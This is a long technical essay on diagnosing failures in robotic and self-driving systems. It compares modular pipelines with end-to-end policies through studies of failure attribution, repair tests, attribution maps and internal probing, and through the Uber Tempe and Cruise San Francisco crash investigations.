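If identifying the stage that caused a failure takes judgement, an auditor will want to know whether different people would choose the same stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, using a simulated household robot that moves between workspaces and handles objects. A language model plans the task and issues short instructions, and a VLA carries them out. The robot failed in 81 of 100 attempts.

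Their rule is a stricter form of the first-fault rule, because it ignores errors from which the robot recovers. The reviewers dismissed an error if one of the next three attempts to continue the task completed the affected step, or if the robot corrected the error later. They then blamed the earliest remaining error that prevented the robot from completing the task. If the robot never got hold of a cup, the fault was in grasping, even if the robot later went through the motions of placing the cup on a shelf.

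OpenAI's Codex proposed three diagnoses for each failure, and human reviewers checked them against the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of where every object was. The reviewers assigned 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation and positioning, and 43 to manipulation.

For 30 of the failures, three reviewers chose a category independently, and all three agreed on 26. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Wang, Li and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa,

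$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is how often two reviewers agree on average and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by guessing in the same proportions. If the other four cases split two to one, then $\bar P = (26 + 4 \times \tfrac13)/30 \approx 0.91$. With about half the cases in manipulation and a quarter in each of the other categories, $P_e \approx 0.38$, which gives the reported value of 0.86. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement. With 11 finer categories, and with the reviewers unaware of which version of the robot they were watching, all three agreed on 24 of 30 cases and kappa was 0.79.

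These good results show that a clear rule can make reviewers assign blame consistently. But reviewers who apply the same rule to the same recording can share a mistake, so the results don't show that the blame is correct. The reviewers also had the simulator's exact object positions, which nobody has after an accident on a real street.

The categories are phases of the task, not separate modules. The same VLA, with the same weights, drives the robot around and moves its arm. So 64 of the 81 failures occurred while one end-to-end network was carrying out instructions, and the reviewers could still sort them into navigation and manipulation by watching what the robot was doing. They evidently didn't need a pipeline to trace a failure to a phase, but they would need more than the video to trace it to what the network perceived or how it chose its movements.

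Wang, Li and colleagues then added four aids, one after another, each aimed at a type of failure they had identified. The success rate rose from 19% to 47%. This comes closer to a repair test, because they ran every version from the same starting conditions and could track which attempts changed from failure to success.

| Added aid | Failures turned into successes | Of these, in the targeted category |
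|---|---|---|
| Example plans from demonstration videos | 8 | 5 |
| Memory of earlier images | 7 | 4 |
| Repositioning the robot's base | 15 | 11 |
| Repositioning its gripper | 10 | 9 |

Of the 40 rescued attempts, 29 had the label that the aid was meant to address. That supports the labels, especially for the base and the gripper. But 12 attempts went from success to failure, so some of the 40 rescues may also have been due to chance.

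In the final system, 21 of the 38 original planning or navigation failures became successes and 12 became manipulation failures. In those 12, the robot chose the right cup and stood in the right place, but then dropped the cup or put it down wrongly. Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47 overall, even though one of the aids targeted them. The first count had hidden these manipulation problems because it used a first-fault rule, which records only the earliest lasting problem and can't show whether the later stages would have worked.

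### Faults between stages

Both rules are meant to find a faulty stage, but a pipeline can fail even when every stage works as specified. Suppose the delivery robot's perception stage measures a pedestrian's distance from the camera, but the reasoner is built to use distances from the front bumper, which is half a metre ahead of the camera. Each stage is correct by its own definition, yet the robot stops half a metre too late. An engineer could fix this by changing either stage. The fault is the mismatch between the two definitions, which can't be found in either stage's log alone.

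*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026), from XPENG Robotics, the robotics arm of a Chinese carmaker, describes a system that looks for such faults in a robot that presents vehicles to visitors. The robot has to find a visitor, greet them, work out which vehicle they want to hear about, move to a suitable spot and present the vehicle. The task has six handoffs from one skill to the next. The system uses automatic rules to check positions and controller states and a vision-language model to judge what the images show, then compares both with each skill's own report. It assigns one of five labels, each tied to a repair, or abstains if there is too little evidence.

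| Label | What the record shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Termination error | A skill reports success, but its result is wrong | Change when the skill counts as finished |
| Handoff-condition violation | The result is right, but the next skill isn't ready to start | Add the missing condition |
| Contract gap | Both skills report success and every listed condition holds, but the step fails | Add the condition nobody listed, if the robot can meet it |
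| Skill-internal execution | The next skill starts properly and then fails | Improve that skill |
| Execution-time invariant lapse | A condition stops holding midway, for example because the visitor walks away | Monitor the condition throughout |

The robot failed ten times in 20 simulated runs. In six of those failures, the skills on both sides of the handoff had reported success, so an auditor who relied on status messages would have found nothing wrong at the point where the task broke down.

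One cause of failure was the handoff from navigation to greeting. The navigation skill finished as soon as the robot reached the right position, but the robot also had to face the visitor for the greeting. In a separate test of this handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed. Li and colleagues added a condition on the robot's heading and retested in simulation and on the physical robot, but they give no failure count from the same test after the repair.

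Before the robot presents the vehicle, the problem is instead that it can't reliably stop in the right place, even though the stages use the same position requirement. It has to stop inside a band 0.30 metres wide, and its smallest step is 0.20 metres. That leaves a margin of 0.10 metres, which is about the size of its typical movement error. The greeting band is 0.40 metres wide, which doubles the margin. With one corrective step, the robot was properly placed in 16 of 20 cases for the greeting and 11 of 15 for the presentation. Smaller steps would help, but adding another condition to the interface wouldn't, so an investigator who diagnosed only a "handoff failure" could recommend the wrong repair.

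The test on real hardware had only eight runs. In all eight, the automatic labels matched human judgement about whether the task had succeeded. Three runs failed or only partly succeeded, and the labels matched the human verdict on the cause in two of them. In one failed greeting, both skills reported success and the log would have shown the robot in the right place, but its estimate of its own position had drifted by 0.10 to 0.20 metres, at least half of the margin.

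### Correcting one stage and rerunning

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combined automatic blame assignment with a repair test. They used a simulator to search for crashes of Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate perception, prediction, planning and control modules. They blamed a module only if that module alone had made an error in the half second before the collision.

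They judged each module relative to its input, so that it wasn't blamed for earlier modules' mistakes. If perception placed a car one metre too far to the left, they shifted the car's true path one metre to the left before comparing it with the predicted path. They counted an error against the planner only if its path ran into objects where the earlier modules had placed them. By this method, the reasoner in the worked example isn't marked wrong for a sensible response to wrong evidence.

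They then reran each crash with the blamed module's output replaced from its first error onwards. The crash counts are averages over three searches.

| Blamed module | Crashes found | Replacement output | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | True object positions | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | True future paths | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | Immediate braking | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | Immediate braking | 100% |

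This strongly supports the perception and prediction labels. In about one case in ten, correct information about other vehicles didn't prevent the crash. Wang, Cheng and colleagues attribute these crashes to unsafe decisions by later modules.

The perfect scores for planning and control are less convincing. There are many acceptable ways to drive, so the researchers had no single correct plan to insert and used an emergency stop instead. Braking hard might also have prevented many of the crashes that they blamed on perception. They would have had to test the emergency stop on those crashes too to show that it specifically identifies planning faults. This is another case of the last-stage problem, since the last stage before the brakes can always be blamed if "correct" means whatever avoids the collision.

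The rule also leaves many crashes unexplained. When the researchers ran two earlier crash-finding methods that don't favour any module, 47 of 98 crashes from one and 190 of 265 from the other failed the single-module standard, typically because several modules had erred. MoDitector searches for crashes caused by one module, so its repair rates apply only to those. Investigators have to explain whatever crash occurs, and in this system crashes that failed the standard were about as common as those that met it, or more common.

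The half-second window can also miss earlier errors. A car at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time. If perception missed a pedestrian for two seconds and detected her just before the window opened, the window would show no perception error. Lengthening it would catch that error, along with many harmless ones. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that moderate random errors in one module's output caused a failure in at most 17% of runs on average, which is consistent with the earlier finding that only some perception errors change the plan.

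A repair also has to be a real improvement. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) tested this on physics and geometry problems with diagrams. In one condition, a small perception-then-reasoning pipeline, a model captioned the diagram without seeing the question, then solved the problem from the caption alone. They then replaced the model's caption with one written by a person and counted how many of the failed problems the model now solved.

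| Model | Physics failures repaired | Geometry failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3% | 58% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 3% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 14% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 6% | 55% |

These are older models, and the problems have little to do with robots, but the spread is still informative. Jaiswal and colleagues read a high figure as a sign that perception was the obstacle, and a low one as a sign that the model couldn't have reasoned to the answer anyway. That reading fits most of the models, which still found the physics problems hard when given a good description of the diagram. But the original physics captions could still have been wrong. When perception and reasoning both fail, correcting only perception leaves the answer wrong, so a repair test on perception alone will miss the perception error.

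The 0% for Gemini-2.5 Flash is harder to attribute purely to reasoning, as the researchers do. Across all geometry problems, the model solved 71.4% with its own captions and 67.0% with the human ones. So the human captions fixed none of its failures and made some right answers wrong. They may have left out details that the model's captions included, or described the figure in a way that suited the model less. Either way, the "correct" captions weren't better evidence for this model, so the test can't show which stage was at fault. Averaged over all five models, accuracy was also slightly lower with human captions than with the models' own on two of the five problem sets.

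An auditor can guard against this by running the repair on successes as well as failures, as Nushi and colleagues did. A correction that breaks many good answers is a poor reference. The auditor should also rerun the failures without any correction, because a partly random reasoner may succeed the second time anyway. Suppose the delivery robot's success rates in the worked example reflect chance on each run rather than differences between crossings. The reasoner would then succeed 30% of the time when rerun on the same wrong evidence and 95% of the time when given the right evidence. One successful rerun therefore proves little, and the correction explains only the 65-point difference between the two rates.

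Rerunning one decision is also easier than rerunning a crash. An auditor who has the reasoner and the log can add the missing pedestrian back to the input and see whether the output changes from "go" to "wait". That doesn't show whether waiting would have prevented the collision, because a robot that waits sees different images from then on, and the pedestrian may behave differently too. Pylot's crashes happened in a simulator, so researchers could rerun them to find out, but after a crash on a real street, someone would first have to reconstruct the street.

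## What can be inspected in an end-to-end policy

Unlike a pipeline, an end-to-end policy has no intermediate record that an auditor can correct before rerunning the next stage. An auditor with a running copy can still change the network's inputs, observe its outputs, and read or overwrite its internal activations. The pipeline is therefore easier to audit only to the extent that these methods fall short.

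### The case for end-to-end training

Tesla abandoned a modular system that was "so much easier to debug". According to Understanding AI, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy explained that the company had found that "codifying human values was really difficult". To pass a cyclist while another car approaches, a hand-written planner needs explicit weights for the cyclist's safety, the oncoming car and the delay to traffic behind, whereas a network can learn the balance from examples of good driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers may spend years writing rules for rare situations. In their account, an end-to-end policy first copies human drivers, then trains on rare and dangerous cases, with rewards for wider safety margins and smoother driving.

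Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Both companies also expect a simple design to perform best as they scale it up. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical reason to avoid separate modules: engineers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. The collisions that Sadeghi and colleagues produced despite near-perfect detection scores support that concern.

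Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov disagrees. He told Understanding AI that a single large model is an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". One problem is validation, since a company has to prove its system is safe and that is hard with a black box. All three companies have commercial reasons to praise their own designs. Elluswamy's remark about debugging is more credible than most because it acknowledges an advantage of the design Tesla dropped. Tesla and Wayve argue that end-to-end training produces better driving, but better driving doesn't make a policy easier to audit.

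### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest test doesn't require access to the network's internals. An auditor runs the policy twice in simulation, changing only one thing between the runs. If a delivery robot waits when a pedestrian is in the scene and goes when she isn't, her presence made it wait.

Such tests can expose faults that success rates don't show. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies that control robot arms: two VLAs and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The policies succeeded in 98.2% to 100% of trials on a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers then changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object in the same scene.

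| Policy | Setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

These robots mostly repeated the task that their training had paired with the scene, but an auditor who saw only the original trials would have concluded that they followed instructions.

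Moving objects or changing the instructions can also reveal how an end-to-end policy behaves. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark in which small changes to objects' positions reduced two VLAs' success rates to zero on every task and π0.5's to at most 38%. In their own test, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, but it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

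These tests cover only the changes someone thinks to make. Ten elements that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 versions of a scene. Changing one element at a time can miss combinations. For example, if a red signal and a pedestrian are each enough to make the robot wait, it will still wait when only one of them is removed. The tests also can't show whether a robot that enters the road in front of a pedestrian failed to detect her or detected her and went anyway.

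### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of the camera images affected a decision. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such maps for three end-to-end driving planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. Each planner takes images from six cameras and outputs a path.

The method covers parts of the images and measures how far the planned path moves. Let $\hat y$ be the path planned from the full images, $\hat y(S)$ the path when only the regions in set $S$ are visible, and $\hat y(V \setminus S)$ the path when $S$ is covered and everything else is visible. The score of $S$ is

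$$F(S) = -\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2 .$$

The first term penalizes cases where $S$ alone can't reproduce the path. The second rewards cases where removing $S$ changes the path. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

Suppose both are 1 and the delivery robot plans to stop at the kerb. The plan shifts by 0.2 metres when only the pedestrian's part of the image is visible and by 3 metres when that part is covered, so her region scores $-0.2 + 3 = 2.8$. A patch of sky might score $-3 + 0 = -3$, because the plan shifts by 3 metres when only the sky is visible and doesn't change when the sky is covered.

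Trying every possible set would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues search in stages:

1. Divide the six images into small regions of similar pixels, and merge neighbouring regions into groups.
2. Add the group that raises $F$ the most, then the next, until the groups are in order.
3. Rank the regions inside each group in the same way, while keeping all higher-ranked groups in the set.
4. Score each region by how much it changed $F$ when it joined.

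Yang and colleagues then tested whether the maps could warn of bad plans. Their idea was that a plan resting on one small patch is fragile, because glare or a passing van could hide that patch. They reduced each map to three numbers. The first is entropy,

$$H=-\sum p\log p,$$

where $p$ is each pixel's share of the total attribution. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. The second measures how widely the attribution spreads within each camera's image, and the third how unevenly it is divided among the cameras.

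They used these numbers to predict path error (the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's) and whether the planned path ran into a labelled obstacle on the nuScenes validation scenes.

| Planner | Rank correlation with path error | Collision AUROC | Collision AUROC on unseen scenes | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 268 s |
| UniAD | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1,270 s |
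| GenAD | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 174 s |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictions ranked the plans by error perfectly, so 0.3 is weak. AUROC is the chance that a plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a plan without one, and guessing gives 0.5. The number and layout of objects in the scene gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps contain more than how busy the street is.

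The warning would still be unreliable in use. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest tenth of unseen samples, they caught only 40% to 42% of the plans with the largest path errors, and about six in ten flags were wrong. Entropy worked best for BridgeAD and UniAD, but spread within the image worked best for GenAD, so an auditor would probably have to fit the warning again for each planner.

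The outcomes are also imperfect measures of danger. No car drove the planned paths, so the test couldn't show whether the planner would have corrected itself a moment later. Guan and colleagues caution that distance from a recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving.

The maps take far too long to compute for use on the road, where a moving car needs a new plan almost immediately. Each map takes between 3 and 21 minutes because every step of the search runs the planner many times. Yang and colleagues' method is still faster than the alternatives they tested. A more thorough search took 106 minutes per sample on UniAD, and a method that covers random parts of the image took 26 minutes and predicted collisions less well.

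The delay matters much less after a crash, when an investigator can wait 21 minutes for a map of the last moment before impact. Routine checks are harder, because computing 1,000 UniAD maps one after another would take about 15 days.

Even a perfect map of which parts of the image influenced the plan doesn't show what the network identified them as. If a pedestrian's region has a high score, the network may have detected a person, a post or a dark shape that often appears before braking. If her region has a low score, she hardly affected the plan, but the map doesn't show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her without using the information. A pipeline's log would at least show whether the perception module had reported her.

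### Outputs decoded from inside the network

End-to-end networks can also produce object lists. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential ones keep structured information inside. UniAD, for example, detects and tracks objects, maps the road, and predicts occupancy (the areas of ground other road users will take up). Waymo's research model EMMA uses camera data to output objects and road layout as well as a planned path. An auditor can compare these outputs with labelled footage, as they would with a pipeline's record.

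The difference is how the output relates to the action. Suppose the network turns sensor data $s$ into internal features $h$, and two separate parts then read those features:

$$h=f(s), \qquad \hat e = D(h), \qquad a=\pi(h).$$

The decoder $D$ produces the readable object list $\hat e$, but the planner $\pi$ does not use that list to compute the action $a$. Deleting the decoder would therefore not change how the vehicle drives.

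A list of objects decoded from a policy's features can be correct even if the planner doesn't use that information. Training rewards the decoder for matching the labels and the planner for matching an expert's path, and neither reward requires the planner to use everything the decoder reads. Suppose one number in the delivery robot's features means "car approaching" and another means "people waiting at the kerb". If people always wait when a car approaches in the training data, the planner can learn to stop the robot based only on the second number. When a car then approaches an empty crossing, the decoder correctly reports the car from the first number, but the robot rolls into the road because nobody is waiting.

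The output would still help an investigator, because it shows that information about the car was available inside the network. However, the planner may not have used that information when the robot went ahead. If the decoded list omits the car, the planner may still have used information about it that the decoder failed to read.

To find out whether the planner uses a piece of information, an auditor has to change that information inside the network and see whether the plan changes. The driving models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* changed their plans in roughly 60% of such tests. Engineers could also make the planner work only from the decoded list, but that would turn the system into a pipeline.

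### Probes, feature dictionaries and steering

An outsider with access to the model can add a probe later, unlike a decoder, which designers have to build into the network. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal activity to predict something, such as which object the instruction names. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged.

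Jiang and colleagues used probes to find out why robots kept reaching for the wrong object. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a probe identified the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy, even though the robots rarely reached for it. The decoder example showed the same gap. But these probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, where an object's name is bound to be detectable, so their accuracy shows that the name entered the network but not that it reached the part that controls the arm.

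The instruction did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the same group of tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. They also found that activity in the network's middle layers grouped mainly by the object named before training on these tasks, and mainly by the scene afterwards. This fits the robots' behaviour, but the researchers don't claim that it caused the failures.

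Grant and colleagues found a similar gap across five VLAs. A probe could tell what kind of instruction a policy had received with over 99% accuracy, while behaviour often changed little when the scene already made the task clear. They also tested causes directly through activation injection:

1. Record the network's internal activity while the robot does task A.
2. Give it the scene and instruction for task B.
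3. At every time step, overwrite part of its activity with the recording from task A.

With injection, π0.5 followed task A's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. A random change of the same size had a chance-level effect. On a real robot arm, injection made π0.5 do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without injection, π0.5 never did the recorded task.

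When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the recording, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores a movement tied to fixed coordinates, with little understanding of the object. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the component that produces the movements. By that point, the network has probably already worked out most of the motion, so a recording from there would send the arm to the old position even if the policy had originally found the object by looking. Without injection, the arm went to the object's new position.

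Feature dictionaries, usually built with sparse autoencoders, represent the network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. They name an entry afterwards, based on the objects or movements that activate it. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 dictionaries and found entries for 79 concepts.

The names can make the entries seem better understood than they are. Switching off a single entry often changed nothing, probably because several entries carried the same information. A dictionary can also appear accurate while losing information the robot needs. One type captured over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when Grant and colleagues ran the robot on the dictionary's version of that activity, average success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The lost information included the difference between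 approaching an object and handling it.

Researchers can also steer a policy by shifting its internal activity in a chosen direction. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and edited the language part of each network to represent a goal. This restored the robot's choice of task in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. They also cite 2025 work that changed a robot's speed and lifting height, and 2026 work that changed which object π0.5 chose. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise the internal activity that precedes success, then pushes π0.5 and another policy towards it.

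Steering is similar to the edit test for a pipeline. It provides better evidence than a probe because it shows that the activity can affect behaviour. But unlike someone editing a pipeline's log, an auditor using steering has to find the right direction first and then check that the edit changes nothing else.

### Diagnosing failures from video and logs

An outsider may have none of this access, only a recording of the failure. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a recording can reveal. The study tested how well eight coding agents, general-purpose AI systems that write and run programs, could control simulated robots. The agents could send movements directly, write a control program or train a policy, so the study isn't a test of end-to-end policies, but diagnosing a failure is a similar problem.

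Wang and colleagues analysed 4,772 failed attempts. AI models had labelled each one using the replay video and logs, without the simulator's record of where everything was. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the labels, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest and reviewed the full set. People checked earlier versions of the labels and turned the errors they found into examples for the labelling models.

The labellers divided each task into stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing the fridge. They attributed the failure to the stage where something irreversible happened, such as a fall. If nothing irreversible happened, they chose the earliest stage with a mistake that the agent never corrected. They then recorded up to two descriptions of what visibly went wrong and up to two root causes.

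The labellers located the failed stage in about 97% of cases but found root causes much harder to identify. In 47% of failures, they could give no cause more specific than "control", and in 21% they gave no root cause at all. Wang and colleagues explain that video and logs often can't distinguish a wrong estimate of an object's position from a wrong movement. A pipeline's record is supposed to make this distinction between perception and action visible.

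Another experiment in the same study suggests that the labels missed many perception problems. When agents had only the robot's sensors, 4% of failures were labeled as perception problems. Yet when Wang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra look up the exact state of every object, its success rate rose from 28% to 45% on 391 tasks. A comparison run without that information reached 31%. The two results don't measure the same thing, because the 4% covers all eight agents and the experiment only one, and exact positions also make movements easier to calculate. But the gap is large enough that the 4% is a poor guide to how often better perception would have helped.

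This was a form of repair test, and it worked because a coding agent can look up extra information and use it in its next step. Most end-to-end policies have no input for an object's exact position, so to run a similar test an auditor would have to edit the camera images or the network's internal activity, with the difficulties described above.

To test the pipeline's advantage directly, researchers could give two groups of auditors the video and robot commands from the same failures, but give only one group the intermediate record. They would then use repair tests to see which group had identified the causes more accurately. *Embodied First Exam* did not make this comparison, because both labelling models worked from the same kinds of evidence.

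The high agreement among reviewers in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* looks better than the vague "control" labels, but the comparison is indirect because the tasks and categories were different. Those reviewers also had the objects' true positions, whereas a pipeline's log contains only the robot's estimates.

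## What crash investigators could learn from recorded intermediate states

After a crash on a public road, investigators work from the system's recordings, footage from other cameras, and whatever the company hands over. Real investigations are therefore the best test of the fifth premise, that outsiders can obtain and use the records. In three American cases, investigators or companies have published parts of what a driving system recorded before it made a serious mistake.

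### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal fault.

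In Uber's pipeline, perception used radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging) to detect objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Prediction then assigned the object a goal that suited its label, such as following its lane, and forecast its path from that goal and its past positions. Whenever the label changed, prediction discarded the past positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

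The log shows how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
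| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's system detected the woman early and kept detecting her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. Each time her label changed, the prediction stage discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The wrong labels hid her movement only because of this rule, which Uber has since changed. An investigator looking for the first fault would blame perception for the labels and could overlook the rule in prediction.

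The planning stage made things worse by delaying the braking. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber worried about false alarms, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the employee time to act. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

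The published log is detailed enough for an outsider to work out roughly how much this design mattered. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began, travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Stopping in that distance requires

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

That is above the software's limit but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could reach on that road. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped much less, because braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach the software's limit, and only 1.2 seconds were left.

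The record also showed that the system had more time to react than the video suggests. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the car's camera recordings only about 2 seconds before. An investigator of an end-to-end car could have looked for her in stored radar and lidar data, but would have struggled to find out what the network had identified her as.

Despite this detail about the software, the NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. Video from a camera facing into the car showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and that she looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact.

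The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by having poor procedures for assessing risk, rarely checking what its operators were doing, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The NTSB listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

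Uber's operators sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but its software did not include crossing there as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The object labels show the effect of that omission, but investigators had to examine how the company managed risk to learn why Uber accepted it.

The log also doesn't show why the labels kept changing. The NTSB writes that the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This explains the missing goal but not the labels, because the NTSB also says the system could forecast a crossing for someone it kept labelling as a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, so it must have been able to apply the label there.

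Uber ran something like a repair test. It put the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, that version included other changes besides the ones to prediction and braking. The rerun suggests that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which of them would have been enough. Volvo ran its own simulation, which assumed ideal sensors. Its standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

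### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which produced a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

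The Cruise car started tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. When the light turned green, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against her signal. The Cruise car predicted she would be clear of its lane by the time it arrived, and it kept accelerating. The prediction was correct. She crossed into the Nissan's lane and stopped there because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

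At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The system did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

The record was good until 2.0 seconds before impact, when the system lost track of her. After that it recognised her only intermittently, the last time at 0.3 seconds. She entered the car's lane at 0.78 seconds, about 6.5 metres ahead, when immediate braking would still have avoided her. The system sent the command to brake and steer about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, because it was no longer tracking a pedestrian.

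The car's front bumper hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, but the collision detector recorded a side impact. A front wheel then ran over her. The car stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again because her body made a wheel slip, which the system treated as a fault in the car's ability to move. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

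The entry "side impact" was readable, and the car's action depended on it. Cruise had designed the car to choose its response based on features of the collision, including where on the car it happened, and in many cases the right response was to pull over. An auditor who had only the entry and the action would have found nothing wrong, because finding the error requires comparing the entry with the camera footage.

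In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise faulted one module, the collision detection subsystem. Cruise wrote that the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and pulled over instead of staying put. Cruise updated the subsystem in its supervised test cars and told NHTSA that a car with the update would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

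This diagnosis explains the dragging convincingly, although Cruise both made and tested it, but it leaves out the first impact. Koopman finds that, before the dragging, the car accelerated towards someone in a crosswalk (where California law requires drivers to slow down), failed to respond to a foreseeable collision in the next lane, lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit, and braked late. Even for the dragging, the collision detector was not the only cause. A mapping error contributed to the car's decision to move, and the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area near the bumper. Koopman also argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. An investigator explaining the woman's injuries would therefore name more causes than a company choosing what to recall, which has reason to name one module that it can update.

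The two accounts also differ on what happened to the pedestrian. Cruise told the regulator that the Nissan had thrown her onto the ground in front of the Cruise car, and described the defect as one that could occur with a pedestrian low on the ground. Koopman concludes, partly from what a remote worker saw, that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran over her. This matters for judging the repair, because a fix for people lying in the road may not cover someone who lands on the hood first.

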